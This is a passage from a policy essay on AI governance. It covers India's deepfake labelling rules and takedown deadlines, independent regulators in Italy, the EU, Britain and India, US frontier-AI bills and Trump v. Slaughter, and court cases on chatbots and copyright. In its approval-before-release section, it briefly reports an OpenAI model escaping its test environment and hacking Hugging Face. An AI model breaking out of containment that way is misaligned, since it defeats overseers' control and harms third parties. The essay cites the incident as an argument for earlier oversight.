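MeitY took more care with its next attempt. On 22 October 2025 it published the draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* for comment, using its rule-making power under section 87 of the IT Act. It notified the final rules 111 days later, on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in India*, they impose India's first binding duties written specifically for AI.

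The draft defined synthetically generated information as any information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". "Information" in the IT Act includes text, so a cover letter written by a chatbot might have needed a label. A retouched holiday photograph might have needed one too. The final definition covers only audio, images and video that appear real and show a person or event in a way that viewers would probably take for the real thing.

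A company whose tool makes such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points back to the tool. It may not let users remove the label or metadata. It must also use technical measures to stop people making certain material, including child abuse images, intimate images without consent, false documents and deceptive portrayals of real people. A social network with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with automated tools or similar means before publishing, and label the post if it is synthetic. Companies that don't comply risk losing their safe harbour.

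| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any information that appears authentic | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events |
| Exclusions | None | Good-faith editing, ordinary documents, translation and accessibility work |
| Label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent, with no set size |
| Time to obey a removal order from a court or the government | 36 hours, as before | 3 hours |
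| Time to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours, as before | 2 hours |
| Time to settle ordinary complaints | 15 days, as before | 7 days |

The first three rows show consultation working. The draft would have required the equivalent of a banner across a video's full width and a tenth of its height, and a six-second warning at the start of a one-minute voice clip. Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, welcomes the new exclusions and calls the end of the 10% label a significant improvement, but criticizes most of the rest.

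The procedure behind the last three rows is harder to defend. The published draft didn't change the deadlines, so commenters had no reason to discuss them. The deadlines also reach well beyond AI. Authorities can order the removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian law, as DW reported, and the three-hour limit applies whether or not a computer made the material. The ministry had a serious reason to want speed, since a faked intimate video does most of its damage in the first day. But that reason best supports the two-hour limit for nudity and impersonation, and doesn't explain why a platform should get only three hours to consider a police notice about a political post.

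Nanda expects platforms to respond by removing too much and relying on automated filters, which are bad at satire and worse in India's many languages. He also objects to a clause, again absent from the draft, that can require a platform to give a complainant the identity of the user who posted the material without a judge or official checking first. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, says such disclosure has to follow due process.

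On the day it published the draft, MeitY also amended the IT Rules to limit the government's own power to order removals. Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised Framework for Takedown Notices to Online Intermediaries* explains that a removal notice must now be in writing, give reasons, name the law and list the exact web addresses. If the notice comes from the police, an officer of at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General must issue it. A top-ranking civil servant reviews all notices every month. This is the kind of self-restraint Posner and Vermeule predict from an executive that wants people to trust it. Less than four months later, the ministry cut the time for obeying a notice by eleven-twelfths. The internal monthly review will catch a bad notice, if at all, long after the post has been removed.

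The final text also contained a mistake, citing only the new code of criminal procedure in two places where it needed the new penal code as well. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a one-page gazette notice, corrected this on 26 February, six days after the rules took effect. Advocates of ministerial rules can point out that Parliament might have needed an amending bill to make the same correction. Opponents can reply that a committee clerk would probably have caught the mistake.

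Parliament was able to ask about the rules after they were made. On 6 August the current junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, explained the new deadlines to the Lok Sabha, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). He listed synthetic text among the threats the government had in mind, although the ministry had removed text from the definition.

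### Is existing law enough for now?

Ministers also have to decide when not to make a rule. In July 2025 India's IT ministry, MeitY, appointed a committee to work out how the country should govern AI. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee's report, came out on 5 November. It adopts seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", mostly from an earlier report for India's central bank.

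Its central argument is that the state should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Regulators for banking, telecoms or health already supervise most of the uses that matter, and existing statutes cover many of the harms. The IT Act and the penal code apply to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent. Parliament can amend the relevant law where a gap appears. The committee's example is the statute against prenatal sex selection, which may need attention because AI models that read medical scans could be misused to determine the sex of a foetus. Companies would adopt voluntary commitments, and regulators could make some of these compulsory as the industry matures. The committee concluded that India doesn't need a separate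 AI law "at this stage".

Prasada defended this position in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, in December 2025. The official release, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), confirms that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

This is a respectable argument about timing, since Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to avoid fixing categories in a statute while nobody knows which harms will matter. But the committee based its "for now" on a current assessment of risks, while recommending that the government develop an India-specific way of assessing risks from evidence of real harm. The national database of AI incidents that would supply much of that evidence is a medium-term item in the action plan. One of the laws the committee relied on, the data protection Act, was not yet in operation because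 its rules were still pending. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's own summary, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability.

A deeper problem is that a minister can't fill gaps in the IT Act itself. The Act's definition of an intermediary dates from an era of telecoms companies and cyber cafes, and the committee doubted that safe harbour covers many systems that generate content themselves. It recommended amending the Act. Eight months later, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and what it does. The February rules bind only intermediaries, so it is unclear whether the labelling duty applies to at least some AI developers, and the ministry can't settle this with another notification. The plan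 to replace the whole Act has existed since 2022, and in March 2024 AZB & Partners expected a draft by that July. Being able to make rules quickly may have made it easier to put off the slower reform.

### Obeying a letter

Critics of the advisories have a more basic complaint, that the IT Act gives the word "advisory" no legal meaning. AZB & Partners concluded that MeitY had not issued the March 2024 letters under any applicable provision, and Vaishnaw himself said that they weren't binding. Yet the first letter came with a deadline and a mention of penal consequences, and it was sent by the ministry that writes the conditions for safe harbour. Ignoring it was a risk, but if a company had challenged it in court, the government would probably have replied that the letter had no legal force to strike down.

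It is hard to tell how far companies obeyed. On 12 March 2024, between the two letters, Google said it had begun restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. Google may have been complying, but it had announced a similar policy the previous December, before the dispute over Modi, so it might have imposed the restrictions anyway.

Even the basic facts about an advisory can be uncertain, because it need not appear in the gazette. JSA dates the December 2023 advisory to the 23rd, while MeitY's own March letter gives the 26th. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* says the revised version reportedly went to eight large companies, which still needed permission. AZB & Partners and JSA both read it as ending the permission requirement and applying to every intermediary and platform. A small developer has little hope of contesting an instruction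 when specialist lawyers disagree about who received it and what is in it.

The best reply is that a non-binding advisory is easy to correct. If Parliament had enacted the permission requirement, start-ups might have spent a year or more waiting for officials to approve their products before the government repealed it. Because the requirement was only in a letter, the ministry could withdraw it after two weeks. The ministry also kept the parts that survived criticism. The request for labels and traceable metadata in the March 2024 letters reappeared in the October 2025 draft and became binding in February 2026, with a clearer definition and a list of exclusions. The advisory was something like a first draft of the rule, which is a better argument for nimble rulemaking than the withdrawal alone.

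A correction like this depends on the ministry wanting to make it, though. In March 2024 the objectors were well-connected companies and the press was paying attention. Those conditions won't always hold, and an advisory that is easy to withdraw is just as easy to issue. In October 2026, during a wave of protests, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). The ministry said platforms' actions must comply with the IT Act and Rules, but a protester whose post is removed under such an advisory has no trade association to complain on their behalf. The following month the government sent streaming services and digital news publishers an advisory on nine subjects, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026).

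In early December, MeitY's newest advisory called on platforms to show people the government notices that led to the removal of their posts, along with the alleged violation. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) adds that separate blocking orders under section 69A of the Act are not covered. The protection is sensible, but an advisory is the ministry's weakest instrument. Unless ministers adopt their 2026 proposal to make advisories binding (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026), a platform must obey a takedown notice within three hours but has no legal duty under the advisory to show it to the user.

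## The case for independent regulators

India's IT ministry issued its March 2024 advisory a few weeks before an election, after a chatbot had offended the government. People who want independent regulators to lead on AI would give that kind of power to officials who don't run for election and whom ministers can't easily dismiss. They also argue that a standing body keeps learning about one subject while ministers change jobs, and that it can act in years when the legislature doesn't find time for a bill.

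In Italy, for example, parliament elects the four members of the data protection authority, the Garante, for seven years. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it trained on and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but he had no power to withdraw it. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check, clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy had no AI statute at the time. The Garante relied on the EU's general data protection law, so it could deal only with problems involving personal data.

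### Why a standing body

James Landis, who helped draft the first US securities laws and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic case in *The Administrative Process* (1938). President Roosevelt's New Deal had given expert agencies power over large parts of the economy. Critics complained that these agencies wrote rules, prosecuted people for breaking them and judged the cases. Landis thought this combination of powers made the agencies useful. A legislature can settle a general policy but can't foresee how an industry will respond to it. A court hears only the disputes people bring to it. An agency can open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, adjust its rules to what it finds and follow the problem through to enforcement. Landis thought expertise came from attending to one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year".

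One reason to shield a regulator from ministers is that policy swings do the House more harm than a constant bias with the same average gap. Expertise alone doesn't require independence, since officials inside a ministry can also spend all year on one subject. In the model that supports delegation to ministers, the House's loss is the square of the gap between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. A regulator who always wants labels 0.2 stricter than the House does therefore causes a loss of 0.04. If ministers alternate between wanting exactly what the House wants and wanting labels 0.4 stricter, the average gap is still 0.2, but the average loss is (0 + 0.16)/2, or 0.08.

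The calculation assumes that the House's preferences stay the same. If voters have changed their minds about AI, a regulator who carries on as before no longer reflects their views, and a new minister's change of direction is a legitimate democratic response.

### Approval before release

The strongest power proposed for an AI regulator is to bar a company from releasing a model until the agency approves it. The usual precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company must get the FDA's permission before testing on people, then run trials in stages and submit the results, and the agency can refuse at each point.

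Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons that also serve as conditions for making it work:

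- The regulator has to know what the product is. A drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer can update a model every few weeks and connect it to new tools.
- Tests have to measure the harms that matter. Drug trials estimate the odds of known kinds of injury. With AI, nobody can yet list all the harms, let alone attach odds to them.
- The check has to come before the danger. Harm from AI can spread to people who never used the product, and it can start before there is a product to approve.
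- Someone has to be responsible. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may put it in front of customers.

Carpenter and Ezell thought governments could meet some of these conditions over time by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and improving the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, noting that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But it too lists seven steps, three of them urgent, that governments should take before requiring approval for frontier models.

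The third condition has since become much less theoretical. According to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A regulator who checks models only when they are sold would be too late to prevent an accident like that.

The FDA is an awkward precedent for independence because it sits inside a cabinet department and the president can dismiss its commissioner. Carpenter's history attributes much of the agency's power to its reputation among doctors, scientists and drug companies, and a statute can't give an AI regulator that kind of reputation.

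### Four designs

| | EU AI Office | Britain's existing regulators | Single regulator proposed for Britain | India's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General-purpose AI models | AI within each regulator's own field | AI in every sector, to protect human rights | Telecom regulator's plan: every sector. Reserve Bank's framework: finance |
| Powers | Demand documents, test models, order changes or withdrawal | Those in existing law | Approval of high-risk uses, with bans on the most dangerous | Telecom plan: binding duties for high-risk uses. Reserve Bank: directions to lenders |
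| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | From none (equality) to 10% of worldwide turnover (online safety) | "Strong sanctions" | Telecom plan: for a new statute to set. Reserve Bank: existing banking penalties |
| Protection from ministers | From national ministers, but not from the Commission | Ministers appoint the boards but don't decide cases | Independence in statute | Telecom plan: independence in statute. Reserve Bank: government can give directions |

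The EU AI Office has the clearest powers over the companies that build the most capable models. Since February 2024, it has been the EU's office for this work, and under the AI Act it supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It enforces stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. It can require access to a model through its programming interface or its source code. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

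The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, so it isn't independent in the usual sense. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or German minister can't order the office to drop a case. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals and wants Europe to have a strong AI industry, and the office itself both promotes and polices AI. A commissioner who thinks a fine would upset a trade negotiation can therefore interfere from within the Commission.

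National market surveillance authorities, which the AI Act does require to be independent, enforce most of the rest of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, complicate this division and may delay intervention. For example, a recruitment firm might sell an agent that sifts job applications and runs on another company's model. If the agent starts rejecting older applicants, the fault may lie in the model, which the European Commission supervises, or in the firm's product, which a national authority supervises. Each may need the other's information before it can act. Some of the national authorities' work will also start later than planned, because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

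Britain has no AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, but gave them no new statutory duty to do so. At least 13 have responsibilities that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The advantage is that these bodies already exist and know their sectors. The financial regulator understands lending, which matters more for judging a credit model than knowing how its developers trained it.

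British regulators' powers vary a great deal. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine up to 10% under the Online Safety Act. The equality regulator, an obvious place to complain about a biased hiring tool, can't impose fines at all. Ministers can also influence regulators without deciding their cases. In January 2025 the government replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business because it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth.

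The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new regulator partly because nobody coordinates the existing ones. A better argument is its finding that large AI developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. Regulating by sector has the same weakness, because a bank's regulator supervises the bank, and the developer of the bank's chatbot may have no equivalent supervisor. A single regulator could deal with the developer directly, but it would still need the sector regulators' knowledge, since whether an AI system is safe in a hospital depends on the hospital as well as the system.

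In July 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India recommended an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to regulate AI in every sector. Its rules would vary with the degree of risk, with binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people. The government did not create the body, and its 2025 Guidelines instead proposed a coordinating group of ministries and regulators.

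India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, took the sector approach. Its expert committee published a framework for AI in finance in August 2025, after a survey of 612 institutions found that about a fifth were using or developing AI. The committee made 26 recommendations, including that lenders' boards approve an AI policy and that lenders report AI incidents. It also advised supervisors to be lenient about a first error if the lender had proper safeguards, so that lenders wouldn't hide mistakes. The recommendations bind lenders only once the Reserve Bank turns them into directions, which existing banking law allows it to do.

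Neither Indian body is fully protected from the government. The Reserve Bank's statute lets the government give it directions in the public interest after consulting the governor, although no government is known to have formally used the power. The government went further with the telecom regulator, dissolving its first board by ordinance in January 2000 after a series of disputes.

### Three bills in Congress

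The United States has no AI regulator, but the federal government already intervenes. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to use an export law when the government wanted to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and independent audits of AI companies, and asked that states stay free to go further.

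Congress had three main proposals before it by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July, seven weeks after its discussion draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a frontier model in that version as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties depended on a company's AI development spending over the previous 36 months, which makes them harder to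 avoid by shifting computing power from training to later use. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have run the system.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the campaigners' main criterion. In July, Scott Peters, one of the bill's supporters, had praised the original version's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of 50 state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

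Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA model. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to do the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* sets out the alternative of sending models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already evaluates them.

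The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government testers inside AI companies to examine models before internal use and before release. This addresses Carpenter and Ezell's worry that models could cause harm before they are sold. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties.

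The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government testing team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that doesn't exist yet. But it also warns that a requirement to pass a test is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run the test. A short-staffed agency would have to delay every release or approve models with little scrutiny.

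All three bills put the regulator under the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. In the past, supporters of independent regulation would have asked for a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but that would now achieve much less.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves

For 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court largely ended this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*,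 a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be free to remove his subordinates because he answers to voters for how they use that power. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and the Court counted all of this as executive power. Roberts also doubted that independence produces government by neutral experts, and thought it often just makes agencies more obedient to Congress.

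Justice Kagan joined the dissent, although she had praised presidential control of agencies in a 2001 article. The positions are compatible because she also accepted in the article that Congress could insulate an agency from the president.

Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the decision probably lets the president remove members of dozens of commissions at will, not only those of the FTC. The Federal Reserve is an exception because of its distinct history, and the Court upheld the protection for its governors on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, that ruling was narrow and rested on Trump's failure to let the governor argue her case. The Court did not decide whether specialist courts such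 as the Tax Court keep their protection, and it did not directly address officials whom agency heads appoint.

Congress probably can't protect the leaders of an AI regulator from removal by the president if the regulator writes binding rules for developers or takes them to court. It might be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, since that looks much less like law enforcement. Congress can also still impose procedural checks. Agencies have to follow notice-and-comment procedures, and courts can review what they do. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote on a commission with members from both parties, so that the president's appointees would need a vote from the other party. That would make it harder to abuse the regulator, but also harder for the regulator to act in an emergency.

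The old protection against dismissal was worth something for AI, though perhaps less than its defenders imply. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order that barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside a year later, after Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners and his AI Action Plan had told the agency to review such orders. However, both Republican commissioners had opposed the order in 2024, so an ordinary change of majority might have had the same result. If the two Democrats had still been in office, they could at least have objected publicly as commissioners.

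### How long a new regulator takes

The obvious objection to a new AI regulator is that the technology will have changed by the time it opens, and the record of recent regulators gives this some support. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and brought its first case, against the bank Capital One, in July 2012. Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, its first duties took effect in March 2025, and Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, for £20,000, in October 2025. The EU AI Office has existed since early 2024 but could not fine a model developer until August 2026. India passed its data protection Act in August 2023, but the rules that set up its Data Protection Board came in November 2025. Those rules gave companies 18 months to meet most of their duties, so penalties for breaching them can't begin before May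 2027.

Much of this time went on consultation and transition periods rather than on building an organisation. Ofcom had existed since 2003 but still took two years to fine anyone under the new Act, because it first had to consult on codes of practice. In the EU and India, lawmakers or ministers deliberately gave companies time to prepare. A minister's rule could include the same delays, and a statute without a regulator would probably need them too.

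Governments can also start building a regulator before legislation passes. Britain's competition authority set up a Digital Markets Unit in April 2021, more than three years before Parliament passed the law that gave it powers. The law took effect in January 2025, and by October the authority had designated Google as a company subject to special rules. CAISI gives the United States a similar head start, since its staff already test frontier models.

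An existing regulator is even quicker, as the Garante's four months suggest, provided that existing law covers the problem and the regulator has enough staff. In 1960, Landis reviewed the federal agencies for President-elect Kennedy and found that the Federal Power Commission would need until 2043 to clear its backlog of natural gas cases, even with three times the staff.

The SAFE AI Act tries to deal with the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this wait the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it in the next one. If that Congress passed it by mid-2027, the government's safety standards would probably not apply until around the end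 of 2028.

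## The case for courts

Courts can deal with AI without waiting for a legislature or ministry, because people can sue under existing law. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

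Courts make rules out of general law in this way, and they also check the rules that legislatures, ministers and regulators make, striking down or repairing the bad ones. The evidence for the first role comes mostly from copyright cases in the United States and Europe, and much of the evidence for the second comes from India.

### Deciding after the fact

Someone drafting an AI statute has to predict which harms will matter, while a judge looks at a harm that has already happened to a particular person, with evidence from both sides. The ruling applies to little beyond those facts, so a mistake does limited damage. In common-law countries, later judges can follow the ruling, extend it, or "distinguish" it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a relevant way.

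In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work better than safety rules when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. Companies take too little care, though, if the harm could exceed what they can pay or if victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers do know more than officials, but a deepfake victim often can't find the person who made the video, and an accident that hurt millions of people would bankrupt most developers.

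Waiting for a case also causes losses, which the model from the earlier sections can roughly estimate. In that model, *ω* is the fact that rule-makers don't know, such as how easily people can remove AI labels, and a House that guesses has an expected loss of 1/12. Suppose that this is a yearly loss, that *ω* stays the same for ten years, and that the House never revises its guess. Its total loss is then about 0.83. A court that takes three years to learn *ω*, then gets the rule exactly right, loses nothing in the other seven. The court does better unless a year with no rule causes more than 3.3 times the loss of a year under the guess. If *ω* changes every four years, that factor falls to 1.3. Case law therefore suits questions whose facts stay the same for much longer than a lawsuit lasts.

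### Copyright and training data

Developers train AI models on copies of large amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. The American copyright statute dates from 1976 and the British one from 1988, and neither mentions training. The EU added exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, in 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI. Judges have had to work out how these laws apply to AI training.

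| Case | Filed | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | May 2020 | February 2025: copying was not fair use | Whether the reasoning covers generative AI |
| Getty Images v Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | November 2025: copyright claim failed, narrow trade mark win | Whether training in Britain would infringe |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | July 2023 | June 2025: fair use on the evidence presented | How to prove that AI-written books harm the market |
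| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | August 2024 | June 2025: training was fair use, keeping pirated books was not | No appeal ruling, because the parties settled |
| Like Company v Google (EU) | April 2025, at the EU's Court of Justice | Hungarian court asked for a reading of EU law | The Hungarian court's own judgment |

The American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material taken from Thomson Reuters. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and the ruling came four years later.

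Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on large language models within two days of each other in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's training on books highly transformative and compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model can be used to flood the market with competing books, and schoolchildren can't. He said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it had offered too little evidence of this harm. Neither decision binds the other judge. Chhabria's ruling also shows how much case law depends on how the lawyers in a case argue it.

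Alsup's ruling still had a large effect. He held that Anthropic had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, whereas Congress had given authors nothing comparable.

During its London trial against Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the company had trained its image generator in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model doesn't store the photographs, though she let Getty appeal that ruling. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German music rights society, holding that a model that could reproduce song lyrics on request contained copies of them. The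 facts differ, but a developer who offers one model in both countries has to account for both rulings.

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google after its chatbot summarised a news article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the summary, and the training behind it, needed the publisher's permission. The Court's reading of EU law binds courts in all 27 member states, so its answer can settle a question far more widely than an ordinary judgment. The Court usually takes about a year and a half to answer, and the national court then has to finish the case.

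At the end of 2026, a developer in the United States or Britain still can't be sure whether it may train on copyrighted work without paying. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Courts have done better on the narrower question of piracy, where the facts were bad for the developer and the law was old.

### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's IT ministry, MeitY, changed the IT Rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit identified as "fake, false or misleading". The rule could cover a deepfake of a minister or a critical newspaper column. Platforms that ignored the unit risked losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and two press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

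The two judges disagreed in January 2024, as Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* recounts. Justice G.S. Patel objected that the government would decide what was true about itself, and he thought platforms would remove lawful posts to protect their safe harbour. Justice Neela Gokhale considered the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse. According to the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* (2024), she thought a platform could add a disclaimer to a post instead of removing it, and that the complaints system protected users well enough.

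A third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel that September, and the court struck down the rule. The judges' main reason was that it went beyond the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the constitution lets the state restrict speech, such as public order and defamation.

The rule never affected users' posts. The government had promised the court that it would not set up the unit while the case was pending, and the Supreme Court of India (2024) recorded that the government had extended an earlier version of this promise 11 times. After the split verdict, the third judge declined to hold the government to the promise. The ministry set up the unit on 20 March 2024, a month before voting began in the general election, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

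The government appealed in December 2024. The Supreme Court took 15 months to call for a response, and in March 2026 it refused to suspend the Bombay ruling while the appeal was pending.

### The takedown portal and the right to a notice

Indian officials have two main ways to get a post removed. Section 69A of the IT Act allows them to order blocking under a procedure with specific safeguards. Section 79(3)(b) removes a platform's safe harbour if it leaves unlawful material up after an official has notified it. The Home Ministry built a portal called Sahyog to send these notices.

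The social network X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no independent power to order removals and that officials were using it to avoid the safeguards in section 69A. X (2025) complained in its pleadings that the state of Punjab had authorised "countless unnamed police officers" to issue notices. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge in September 2025, and X appealed, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*.

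X lost in court but got part of what it wanted from MeitY. A month after the judgment, the ministry issued an amendment that let only senior officers send police notices. Nishith Desai Associates linked the change to platforms' complaints about vague notices from officials of doubtful authority. X had raised the same complaints in Karnataka.

A year later, a court decided a case on the basis of that amendment. On 21 August 2026 a police superintendent in Haryana, an officer below the required rank, had Facebook block the page of the news company Haryana 24 News Network. The police said one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim. The company said nobody had notified it. On 5 October Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the police notice aside, and Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of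 takedown order* quotes him calling it "sheer highhandedness". Mehta's *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders* reports that he ordered Facebook to restore the page within 24 hours.

Dahiya could have ruled only on the officer's rank, but he also addressed the lack of notice to users. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), the rules don't require anyone to tell users about takedown orders. He held that natural justice, the principle that people should get a chance to answer a decision against them, requires it anyway. He therefore read into the rules a requirement that users receive a copy of a notice when the platform does. Adding a requirement to a rule is gentler than striking the rule down, and it leaves the ministry free to keep the rest.

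The case did not involve AI, but Singh (2026) notes in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the February 2026 amendments clarified that synthetic media counts as "information" under the IT Rules. A police notice about a deepfake goes through the same procedure, so the ruling also covers the deepfake's maker.

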